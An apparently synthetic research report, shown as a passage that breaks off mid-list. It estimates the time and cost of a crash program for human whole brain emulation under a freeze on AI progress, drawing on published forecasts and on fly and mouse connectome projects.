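# How long a crash program for human brain emulation would take, and what it would cost, without more advanced AI

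## What would the program have to deliver, and what does freezing AI mean?

Whole brain emulation means copying a brain into a computer so closely that the copy behaves as the brain does, and for the same internal reasons. By early 2026 nobody had done this for any animal, not even a roundworm with 300 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons in about 1,200 cubic centimeters.

Some of the interest in how long emulation would take comes from AI policy. A strategy update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024) calls for a halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI and mentions human emulation as one thing researchers could pursue instead. Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on AI safety, remarks that emulation might take long enough to make such a pause necessary. If a pause has to last until emulation arrives, whether the plan can work depends heavily on how long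 that takes.

### Neurons, synapses and the three jobs

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons. Most neurons fire a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when those signals are strong enough together. The spike travels down a thin fiber to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes its signal to the next. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. A brain learns and remembers through such changes in its synapses and wiring, which are called plasticity.

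The number of synapses in the human brain is uncertain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at 170 trillion, or about 2,000 per neuron. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, writes that a recent model with 600 synapses per neuron had five to ten times too few. That implies a total of 260 to 520 trillion (own calculation: 86 billion neurons × 3,000 to 6,000 synapses). This uncertainty carries over directly to any estimate of how much memory an emulation needs.

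*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into three jobs. One is to record the activity of living neurons, either with electrodes that pick up individual spikes or through microscopes, using proteins that glow when a neuron is active. Researchers use the recordings to help set the model's parameters and later to check the model against them.

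Technicians map the brain's wiring after death. In the standard method, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and photograph every section with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them.

The remaining job is to build and run the model. Programmers write equations for how each neuron turns its inputs into an output, fill in the numbers from the recordings and the map, and connect the model to a virtual or robotic body. When the model's activity or behavior differs from the animal's, they collect better data.

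At human scale, mapping the brain is more feasible than recording its activity. Dead tissue can be preserved, so mapping mostly requires more machines and more time, but recording has to be done while the tissue is alive. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. A human program would therefore have to work out how most neurons behave from their shape and molecules alone, an unsolved problem known as the structure-to-function problem.

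### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation can match a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation must match them by reproducing their internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, because those are in the text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory from the wiring that stores it, or report that there isn't one. More training on the same diary wouldn't fix this, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

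Having the right number of neurons isn't enough either. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion, but they largely guessed the connections. Schons explains that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells.

The popular term "digital twin" further blurs the line between simulation and emulation. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses it for a copy of one particular brain that can still learn and adapt, which would be a very demanding emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on brain data that scientists will collect over five years. A model that predicts such data, however accurately, is a simulation unless it also reproduces the brain's underlying mechanisms.

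The requirements for an emulation are partly a matter of judgment. Zanichelli and colleagues accept a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Schons concedes that no official list of components exists and proposes his own: the wiring diagram, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells, modulating systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has all of these.

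### A map, a generic brain, a particular person

People who talk about "uploading a brain" can have quite different products in mind, and each has its own price.

The least of them is a human connectome, a data set that does nothing by itself and cannot learn. A connectome can be far from a working model. Researchers published the worm's in 1986, and four decades later there is still no faithful emulation. Critics of the field like this example, but Schons fairly replies that the worm is hard to record because it twists and swings its head faster than tracking software can follow. The best recordings catch only about half its neurons. Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 a group at UC Berkeley ran a model based on the fly's complete wiring, fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, and got activity that matched real flies reasonably well. However, most of the virtual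 brain was silent during the test, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

A generic emulation is a working model of a human brain, assembled from many brains, without any particular person's memories. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because no single brain will yield enough data. The 1986 worm map was a composite of several animals, which was acceptable because worms have such similar wiring. Human brains vary more, so fragments from different people would not join up neuron to neuron. A human version would more plausibly take most of its wiring from one donor and its rules for how neurons behave from many people and animals. Some of the donor's memories might survive, but the program would not be required to preserve them.

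A personal emulation must preserve one individual's memories and character. It needs a better map, because tracing errors that leave a generic brain in working order could still destroy a specific memory. However, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that people probably differ mostly in their wiring, and much less in the rules by which synapses change. If so, the cost of discovering those rules falls mainly on the first emulation, while each new person needs a new scan and tracing.

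Whether a generic or personal emulation can learn depends on whether its builders include plasticity. The LessWrong post sorts the relevant neural processes by speed. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and the equations for this are well established. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and whole synapses grow or disappear over days to weeks. Slower processes involve more molecular machinery and are less well understood.

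An emulation with frozen synapses would leave out the brain's slow changes. It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, and an emulation of a specific person could still hold the memories already stored in its wiring, but no emulation with frozen synapses could form new lasting memories. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity would be stranger, and the post compares it to a person after long exposure to a drug, who is recognizable but has altered learning, mood and personality.

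This affects how to read cost estimates. Schons lists plasticity as a necessary part, yet the LessWrong post interprets his forecast for a human emulation as describing a model with frozen synapses. Such a model would be a milestone, but it would be of little use to anyone hoping for emulated researchers who spend years on a hard problem. They would have to pay for plasticity as well.

### How big the job is

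| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Fruit fly, adult | 140,000 | about 0.1 mm³ |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 100,000 | about 0.1 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200,000 mm³ |

The worm's neurons run throughout its body, with about half in the head, so it makes sense to measure the whole body. The fly and fish volumes are round figures.

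The big jumps in neuron count are from fly to mouse (500 times) and from mouse to human (1,200 times). A human brain has 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but 2,400 times the volume, because its neurons are about half as densely packed (own calculation: 86 billion ÷ 1,200,000 mm³ is about 72,000 per mm³, against 70 million ÷ 500 mm³, or 140,000, in the mouse). Imaging costs follow volume, so multiplying a mouse project's imaging costs by the increase in neurons would give about half the correct figure for a human brain.

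### What "frozen AI" means

Frozen AI is the assumption that no general AI model better than those of December 2026 becomes available. A general model is one that handles many kinds of task, such as the large language models that write code and analyze data. The assumption leaves open what happens to everything else, so it has three reasonable readings.

On the baseline reading, every model in use in December 2026 stays in use, and people may keep improving narrow networks that trace neurons through images. One such network, Google Research's PATHFINDER, cuts human correction work about 80-fold, according to Schons. On a stricter reading, people may keep using PATHFINDER and its rivals but may not improve them. On the strictest reading, scientists would keep these frozen tracing networks but lose the general models, and would go back to writing software and analyzing data without them.

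The baseline is the closest to what advocates of a pause have written down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft treaty that would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is a low limit, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many. Existing models would remain in use, and the draft explicitly exempts safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. AI for tracing neurons would seem to qualify. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also leaves room for narrow biotech AI, but it favors biological enhancement of people and doesn't mention emulation.

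A real treaty could still restrict the program more than the baseline does. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into new AI algorithms. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and inspectors would check that they use only approved methods. A team could probably train a larger tracing network of a familiar design, but it might have to wait for permission to train a new kind of network, or be refused, which would put it closer to the stricter reading. The draft also requires any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. A human emulation would need far more chips than that, so inspectors would monitor it.

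The agreement could last for decades, and Scher and colleagues argue that even five years might be too short. Under all three readings, microscopes, chemistry and ordinary computing could keep improving during that time.

### What a crash program can buy

A crash program has so much funding that money no longer limits its speed, and its managers start later stages before earlier ones have finished, accepting that some of the work will be wasted. Such a program can therefore take less calendar time than an ordinary one but more labor and money.

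Schons cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. That is about 100 scope-years, where a scope-year is one microscope working for one year. A hundred microscopes could do the same work in one year, and 1,200 could do it in a month (own calculation: 100 scope-years × 12 months). The amount of imaging stays the same, as do, roughly, the hours spent tending the machines. But the one-month version costs more because it needs 60 times as many microscopes as the five-year version, and they stand idle afterwards unless there is another brain to scan.

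More money can't speed up some steps. The LessWrong post estimates that chemical preparation of the tissue takes at least several weeks, however many technicians there are, and that lab-grown neurons take several months to mature before they can be used in experiments. Experienced staff are also scarce, and their number can't grow a hundredfold in a year, as a budget can. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighboring fields included.

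The cautious order of work is to learn the rules of neuron behavior, test them on a complete mouse emulation, and only then scan a human brain. A crash program would start the human scan earlier, before it knew whether it was labeling the right molecules. If it missed an important one, it couldn't go back and label it, because the scan destroys the tissue. For a generic emulation, the program could find another donor and pay for another scan, but for a personal emulation the loss would be permanent.

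## What durations and costs have been published?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate for exactly this program, with unlimited money and AI frozen at the level of December 2026. The existing estimates are of when computers will be fast enough, what the microscopes would cost, or when a field with ordinary funding might achieve emulation. Their dates range from before 2040 to the end of the century, and their costs from about $10 billion to $500 billion.

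### Forecasts from the price of computing

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which became the field's standard reference, after a two-day workshop at Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. This holds only if an electrophysiological model, which divides each neuron into thousands of small compartments and calculates the electrical state of each, is detailed enough.

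Their dates come from computing prices. For each level of detail, they estimated how many operations per second a human brain model needs. They extended two price trends, a fast one from supercomputers and a slow one from ordinary computers, to find the first year in which $1 million would buy a fast enough machine. They also gave dates for $1 billion, which they called a "Manhattan project" after the American effort to build the atomic bomb.

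| Level of detail | Operations per second | $1 million computer (fast / slow trend) | $1 billion computer (fast / slow trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 / 2042 | 2008 / 2023 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 / 2068 | 2022 / 2049 |
| Electrophysiology plus the cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044 / 2087 | 2033 / 2068 |

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the last column themselves by subtracting 11.1 years on the fast trend and 19.1 years on the slow one. "Before mid-century" roughly matches the slow-trend date for a billion-dollar computer running an electrophysiological model.

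The fast trend has already proved too optimistic. Under that trend, a $1 million computer could have run a human brain model with simple neurons in 2019. Schons estimates that in 2026 such a model would need about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. A $1 million budget would allow $50 per GPU, far less than one costs.

Sandberg and Bostrom imagined scanning the brain with 1,000 electron microscopes, each with 1,000 beams, in a little under four years, but they didn't estimate what the microscopes would cost. They did consider where extra money would speed up the work. A funder can fairly easily buy more scanning or computing power if either is the bottleneck, but extra money helps less if the bottleneck is a gap in the understanding of neurons.

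Six years later one of the two tried to put probabilities on the date. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, wrote a program that picks a value for each uncertain input at random, works out when emulation would arrive, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run goes like this:

1. Pick a level of detail from a bell curve centered near electrophysiology, and convert it into operations per second.
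2. Pick a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely.
3. Draw a random sample from historical data on computing prices, with repeats allowed, and fit an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens. The hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough power.
4. Pick a year within the next 30 in which serious research on scanning starts, with every year equally likely.
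5. Pick how long scanning then takes, from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. A negative result counts as positive.
6. Pick how long it takes to learn to turn a scan into a working model, from the same starting year but with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

In the runs that succeed, the median arrival date is 2064, and the middle half fall between 2053 and 2080. 2.4% arrive before 2040. In about 20% of runs, computers never become good enough, so about 40% of all runs produce an emulation by 2064 (own calculation: 50% × 80%). Sandberg warns against taking the 20% seriously as a chance of failure.

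The median depends heavily on the computing curve. A different set of historical prices gives a median of 2059, but 51% of runs then never succeed. A plain exponential, which has no ceiling, gives 2115, because it follows the slow long-run average and misses the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg describes his model as largely a combination of his own guesses. The model also assumes that someone can eventually learn to interpret a scan.

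The average starting year in the model is 2029 (own calculation: 2014 plus half of 30 years), so a crash program launched in 2027 would be only two years ahead. A bigger computer budget helps more. Each factor of ten brings the hardware forward by 3.7 to 6.4 years on the 2008 price trends, so spending $100 billion instead of $1 billion would bring it forward by 7 to 13 years (own calculation). But hardware arrives last in only 56% of the runs. Neuroscience arrives last in 35%, and in those runs a bigger computer doesn't help at all. Scanning arrives last in another 8%, but the model has no scanning budget, so it can't be used to estimate how much time more microscopes would save.

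Other writers have given a broad period rather than a specific date. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) judged that someone would most likely succeed by 2063. One of the two biggest uncertainties they identified was whether engineers could build tiny probes that record from neurons inside a living brain. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *Whole brain emulation*, considers emulation likely this century unless another form of AI comes first, and cites Eth and colleagues in support. That exception doesn't apply here because this report assumes no more advanced AI, but "this century" is still too imprecise for planning a program.

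### What unlimited money might buy

The proposal closest to a crash program is by David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad. In a 2023 talk, he described a plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, "maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". He then discussed it with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the LessWrong user jacobjacob in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), which gives a duration of 15 years and a cost of about $500 billion.

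Davidad's plan is expensive because he thinks a wiring map isn't enough. People can react within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for chemicals to drift far, so he argues that quick thinking must depend on synapses and on electrical signals across cell membranes. Those signals in turn depend on proteins in the membrane. There are probably dozens of importantly different kinds, and electron microscopes can't tell most of them apart. He would therefore swell the tissue in a gel, label the proteins with fluorescent tags and photograph it with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer at a time. Asked to show where the cost came from, he did the sum on the spot:

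- The brain and spinal cord fill about 1,400 cm³. Swollen 11 times in each direction, they fill about 1.9 m³.
- One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
- Finishing in ten years, or about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, takes roughly 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, they cost about $120 billion.

The microscopes thus account for about a quarter of the $500 billion. Nobody itemized the rest, but most of it would presumably go to research and operations.

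Davidad also priced a much cheaper scan using synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays and can image thick pieces of tissue quickly. He assumed that engineers could make today's method ten times faster, and estimated that the scan would need about 300 X-ray stations at $10 million each, or $3 billion in total. But X-rays can distinguish few if any protein labels, so this scan is enough only if researchers can learn from smaller samples how to predict the proteins from the shapes of neurons and synapses. Davidad was about 70% confident that membrane proteins would be an obstacle. Whether this prediction is possible makes a 40-fold difference in imaging cost (own calculation: $120 billion ÷ $3 billion), so a crash program should try to find out before ordering imaging equipment in bulk.

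Mass production might also make the microscopes cheaper. One participant suggested that the price could fall by 20% each time the number built doubles. Going from one microscope to 600,000 takes about 19 doublings, so the last ones would cost 1.4% as much as the first. That figure is probably too low, because companies already make these microscopes and today's price of $200,000 already includes some of the savings. If they had already built 1,000, for example, about nine doublings would remain, and the last microscope would cost about 13% of today's price (own calculation: 0.8 to the power of 9.2).

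Of the several objections in the replies, the one about learning seems the strongest. Davidad's argument from reaction times covers thinking that takes a few seconds, but research takes weeks and changes the researcher's brain. Another commenter added that some learning in roundworms happens through slow protein changes inside neurons, which a model of membranes and synapses would miss. Davidad conceded that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, so his estimate of 15 years and $500 billion is for a personal emulation with synapses that don't change. He also said he was no longer pursuing uploading.

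A commenter called jbash objected that nobody could run the resulting upload. He estimated that it would need 300,000 times the processing power of the language model GPT-4, or about $30 billion of hardware, and argued that heat and wiring would make it impossible to put that many chips together. He later accepted that his ratio of synapses to model parameters was ten times too high, which lowers his estimate to about $3 billion (own calculation), less than 1% of a $500 billion budget.

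One worry raised in the dialogue is harder to resolve with money. When a simulation doesn't match the living tissue, the error may be in the simulation, the scan or the experiment, or the brain may have some process that nobody thought to measure. Rushing these checks risks having to repeat very expensive work, but taking longer adds to salary costs. The 15 years seem to leave little time for repeats, since the imaging alone takes ten.

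### The estimates from 2026

Schons gives the most complete recent estimate. He thinks a convincing emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, could exist in three to eight years and cost around $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first mouse emulation to arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion. The first human emulation would follow by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars.

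He calls these figures optimistic and gives them huge error bars. The mouse or the human could easily cost ten times as much, and the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. His human estimate is 21 to 23 years from the end of 2026, or 41 to 73 years with the extra time (own calculation, taking "late 2040s" as 2047 to 2049). The cost could reach hundreds of billions. All these figures are for a generic emulation.

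By simple extrapolation from the mouse, Schons puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion, and further ones at tens of billions. The first map would then cost more than his estimate for the complete emulation, which includes a map. This is probably because the $100 billion uses today's prices for microscopes and storage, as he explains in a footnote, while the lower total is a forecast for the 2040s. If half the cost of the emulation goes on the map, mapping has to become four times cheaper for a total of $50 billion, or ten times cheaper for a total of $20 billion (own calculation: $100 billion ÷ $25 billion and ÷ $10 billion).

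According to Schons, the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first roundworm, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. This is roughly a tenfold fall every 17 years (own calculation, taking 2024 as the end date), so another tenfold fall by the late 2040s would fit the trend. But much of the past saving came from software taking over tracing from people, and the $100 billion figure already depends on software doing nearly all the correction too, so the next tenfold fall has to come mostly from microscopes, chemistry and storage.

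Earlier forecasts of cheap mapping also call for caution. A 2013 cost analysis projected that electron microscopes could image a whole mouse brain for less than $100 million, and that light microscopes might produce the complete map for less than $10 million. Ten years later, the Wellcome Trust put the imaging alone at $200 million to $300 million.

The $100 billion figure is the better starting point for a crash program, because Schons's lower total depends on waiting for prices to fall, and a crash program is meant to avoid waiting. The program's enormous orders might bring prices down, as the moonshot's supporters hope, but it would have to pay for the early, expensive machines itself.

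Similar numbers appear in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the longer report by Zanichelli and colleagues. It sorts possible projects by budget:

- About $100 million or more pays for an insect-scale emulation or a first mouse connectome.
- About $1 billion or more pays for a mouse emulation effort or maps of parts of a human brain.
- About $10 billion or more pays for a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies to work on human emulation, on the scale of the Human Genome Project or the physics laboratory CERN.

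The human tier's note, "in about a decade or more", most naturally refers to when such a coalition might form, so it is closer to a starting date than a finishing date. One of the summary's charts also sets the budget for a human connectome at $100 billion, so the "or more" after $10 billion can mean ten times as much.

Machine Heart's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?* reports an estimate by Isaak Freeman, a former doctoral student at MIT, that about 50,000 H100 chips would provide enough computing power to emulate a human brain in under ten years. He still expects the whole project to take several decades and cost many billions of dollars, because of the work needed to gather the data and connect the chips.

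The 2026 LessWrong post on emulation and AI broadly accepts Schons's dates and concludes that human emulation is unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, which its author expects within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. That comparison doesn't matter if AI stops advancing. He also thinks research spending of hundreds of billions of dollars, on the scale of AI investment, would meaningfully shorten the wait for emulation, but he doesn't expect anyone to spend it.

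These estimates are not fully independent. Sandberg co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, built the 2014 model and took part in the 2023 dialogue. Schons and Freeman together started the report by Zanichelli and colleagues in November 2024, and the LessWrong post draws most of its evidence from that report. If several of the estimates agree on the 2040s, that is weaker confirmation than agreement among separate teams would be.

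### Adjusting the estimates

The table compares the estimates that give a date or a total cost.

| Estimate | End point | Date | Money | Role of AI | With unlimited money and frozen AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation of a particular brain | Before 2050 | $1 million or $1 billion, for the computer only | None in the dates | Earlier from money, later because computing prices fell more slowly than on the fast trend |
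| Sandberg, 2014 | One human emulation in real time | Median 2064 | $1 million to $1 billion, for the computer only | None | Earlier, mainly where hardware is the hold-up |
| *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, 2023 | Personal emulation, probably unable to learn | Before 2040 | Unlimited; about $500 billion | Expected to help | Later |
| *State of Brain Emulation 2025* | Human emulation project | In a decade or more | $10 billion or more | Not specified | Earlier start, higher cost |
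| Schons, 2026 | Generic emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Tens of billions, or ten times that | Helps in places | Earlier from money, slightly later from frozen AI, higher cost |
| Freeman, in Machine Heart | Human emulation | Several decades | Many billions | Central to his case | Earlier from money, later from frozen AI |

Only davidad's estimate assumes unlimited money, and none of the estimates assumes frozen AI in the sense used here. The two older forecasts come close, because they don't count on AI to do any of the research. They may be too pessimistic about AI's contribution. Davidad says deep learning began to speed up neuron tracing substantially in 2017, so a program with AI frozen in December 2026 would start with much better tracing software than anyone had in 2008 or 2014.

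The moonshot's date most clearly needs to move later, because its 15 years start when the money arrives, and nobody has provided it. A program starting in January 2027 wouldn't finish until around the beginning of 2042, even if everything else in the plan were right (own calculation). The participants also hoped for AI assistants that could run tests in parallel and help find the cause when a simulation and an experiment disagree. AI has improved a lot since 2023, so a program with frozen AI would already have some of this help. But it couldn't count on the more capable systems that davidad thought necessary to plan the manufacture of the microscopes and manage their repair.

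Schons's estimate needs a smaller correction for frozen AI, because he doubts that AI speeds up the whole process very much. Tissue takes time to prepare, and the work has dozens of steps that depend on one another. Unlimited money should bring his date forward, but he doesn't say how much of the wait until the late 2040s comes from lack of funds and how much from experiments that have to happen in order. A crash program might save a decade or more if the wait is mostly due to lack of funds, but even $500 billion would save only a few years if it is mostly due to the order of the experiments.

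The estimates also have different end points. A personal emulation would take longer than Schons's generic one, and adding the ability to learn would lengthen davidad's schedule, by an amount that nobody has estimated.

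## What have the fly and mouse projects cost so far?

The more recent of these estimates scale up from a few real maps. The fruit fly has the largest brain anyone has mapped completely, and the largest mouse map covers about one five-hundredth of the brain.

### Three maps of the fly

FlyWire, the first map of a whole adult fly brain, began at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Davi Bock's lab there took 21 million electron microscope images of one female's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The images came out in 2018 and the map in 2024. In between, software traced the neurons (segmentation) and people corrected its mistakes by hand (proofreading).

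*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) counts 139,255 neurons and estimates that proofreading them took about 33 person-years. At 2,000 hours per person-year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron (own calculation). Fly labs around the world first proofread the neurons they wanted to study, and central teams at Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the rest, with some help from volunteers.

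The map has large gaps. Software detected about 130 million synapses, but only 54.5 million, or 42%, link two identified neurons (own calculation). Most of the missing synapses are on twigs, the thin end branches that receive signals, because the proofreaders spent less time reattaching twigs. These gaps do limited harm because a fly neuron usually contacts its partner through several synapses, so a map can miss half of them and still show that the two are connected. When the team proofread 826 neurons a second time, very little changed. FlyWire also leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between neurons, because finding them requires sharper images.

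Two later maps add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, imaged a male with seven microscopes over 13 months, or about 7.6 microscope-years (own calculation). Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped a female. Over about three and a half years, 155 people proofread this second map, known as BANC ("brain and nerve cord").

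| Map | Tissue | Neurons | Proofreading | Time per neuron | Synapses linking two identified neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire (2024) | Female brain, 0.0175 mm³ of synapse-rich tissue | 139,255 | 33 person-years | 28 minutes | 42% |
| Male nervous system (2025) | Brain and cord, 0.082 mm³ imaged | 166,691 | 44 person-years | 32 minutes | 40% |
| BANC (2026) | Female brain and cord, 7,010 sections | 155,916 | 38.6 person-years | 30 minutes | 18% |

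The times per neuron (own calculations) barely differ, so the newer projects didn't need less labor per neuron than FlyWire. The big saving came earlier. According to the review *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour*, proofreading the fly's central brain, about 40,000 neurons, takes around 2,000 person-years with older methods and 30 with newer ones. Thirty person-years is still 1.5 hours per neuron (own calculation), but neurons in the central brain are about three times as long as the visual-area neurons that make up most of FlyWire. The similar times don't show that progress has stopped, because the three teams worked partly at the same time, and Google released PATHFINDER only in 2025, too late for most of their work.

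All three maps are usable in late 2026, but they differ in completeness. The paper on the male map and Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* both describe that map as "finished", meaning that its makers have found and corrected essentially every neuron that can be traced. However, 60% of the detected synapses still lack an identified neuron on at least one side. BANC is the least complete. It lacks the outermost layer of the visual system, with about 9,400 neurons, and its neuron count includes some that people have only roughly proofread. Its team still accepts contributions.

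The dollar cost of the fly maps is less clear than the labor they took. At Schons's figure of $100 per neuron for small animals, FlyWire would have cost about $14 million, including imaging (own calculation).

### A cubic millimeter of mouse

In 2016 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a program called MICrONS to record and map one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex. Its budget, widely reported as about $100 million, also paid for AI research. The main results came out in 2025.

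BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?* describes how three groups of researchers divided the work. One recorded activity in a piece of the mouse's brain while the mouse watched video clips. Another cut that piece into more than 25,000 layers and imaged them with several electron microscopes. The third used AI to reconstruct over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. About 120,000 of the cells are neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* reports that the data fill 1.6 petabytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes.

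Nine years of work therefore mapped 0.2% of a mouse brain, and most of that map is still a rough draft. At publication, people had fully proofread only about 2% of the neurons. According to Schons, proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more because it is much larger and has far more branches. At 40 hours each, the 2% would have taken 48 person-years, more than any of the fly maps took, and the other 98% would take about 2,350 more (own calculation: 117,600 neurons × 40 hours ÷ 2,000). A human sample of about the same size is even less complete. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

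In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a larger program, the $150 million BRAIN CONNECTS. According to Schons, it aims to scan about one thirtieth of a mouse brain, or about 17 mm³ (own calculation), by 2028, and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Zanichelli and colleagues give a smaller target of 10 mm³ for current projects. Either scan would cover much more than MICrONS did, but would leave more than 95% of the mouse brain unmapped.

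NIH was cautious about the timing before the program began. John Ngai, then director of the agency's BRAIN Initiative, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that technology would need at least five years to improve enough for scientists to start mapping a whole mouse brain. He thought they could "grind through a whole mouse brain" with the methods available then, but evidently didn't want to plan on it.

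The BRAIN Initiative, which pays for BRAIN CONNECTS, lost 40% of its budget in 2024 and another 20% in March 2025, or about half in total (The New York Times, 2025; own calculation: 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%). The newspaper called the future of the mouse map uncertain. The initiative was still inviting applications in 2026, but The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) describes a call that gave researchers about a month to apply. The targets for 2028 and 2033 date from before the cuts, so they now look optimistic.

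Bock, whose lab imaged the FlyWire brain, is moving away from giant maps. He is now at the University of Vermont, and his new $19 million project will image smaller samples for biologists who lack access to the technology. A crash program could offer researchers like him much bigger budgets, but it would have to persuade them to change their plans.

### The Wellcome plan for a whole mouse

The most detailed plan for a complete mouse connectome is still the Wellcome Trust's *Scaling up connectomics*, which recommends a 10-to-15-year goal. Its experts expect only a handful of centers in the world to do the imaging, while people in many places could share the later software work. They also call for many smaller samples with recorded activity or labeled molecules, because a wiring map alone includes neither.

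Later writers quote the plan's figures somewhat differently. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts its costs stage by stage for E11 Bio, a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods. Schons gives a wider range for imaging and adds the number of microscopes and the amount of data. Put together, the plan looks like this:

| Stage | What it needs | Cost | Time |
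|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 20 electron microscopes | $200–300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning and segmenting the images | Computing | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | About 100,000 person-years | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |
| Storing the raw images | About 500 petabytes | Over $1 billion | Not stated |

The total is about $9 billion to $23 billion (own calculation). If the stages ran one after another, the work would take 14 to 22 years. Schons quotes a maximum of 17 years, which would require some overlap between stages if proofreading takes the full 15. Payne's proofreading costs also contain a mistake or a missing assumption. He gives $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which comes to $14 billion to $30 billion, but his total is $7 billion to $21 billion. The yearly figure would have to be $1 billion to $1.4 billion to match (own calculation). His proofreading total is probably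 safer to use than his yearly figure, because Schons reports the same range.

Imaging is a small part of the Wellcome budget only because the plan assumes very fast microscopes. Twenty of them would image 500 mm³ in five years, or 5 mm³ per scope-year. The male fly project imaged about 0.011 mm³ per scope-year, about 460 times less (own calculation). The comparison is a little unfair, since fly neurons are much finer than mouse neurons and Berg and colleagues used a slower, more precise kind of microscope. Still, the fly projects don't show that the Wellcome imaging budget is realistic.

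Proofreading is where the plan becomes really expensive, and also where it is least certain. A hundred thousand person-years is 2.9 hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Other reasonable ways to estimate the labor give very different answers (own calculations):

- At FlyWire's 28 minutes per neuron, a mouse would take about 17,000 person-years. This is surely too low, because mouse neurons are bigger.
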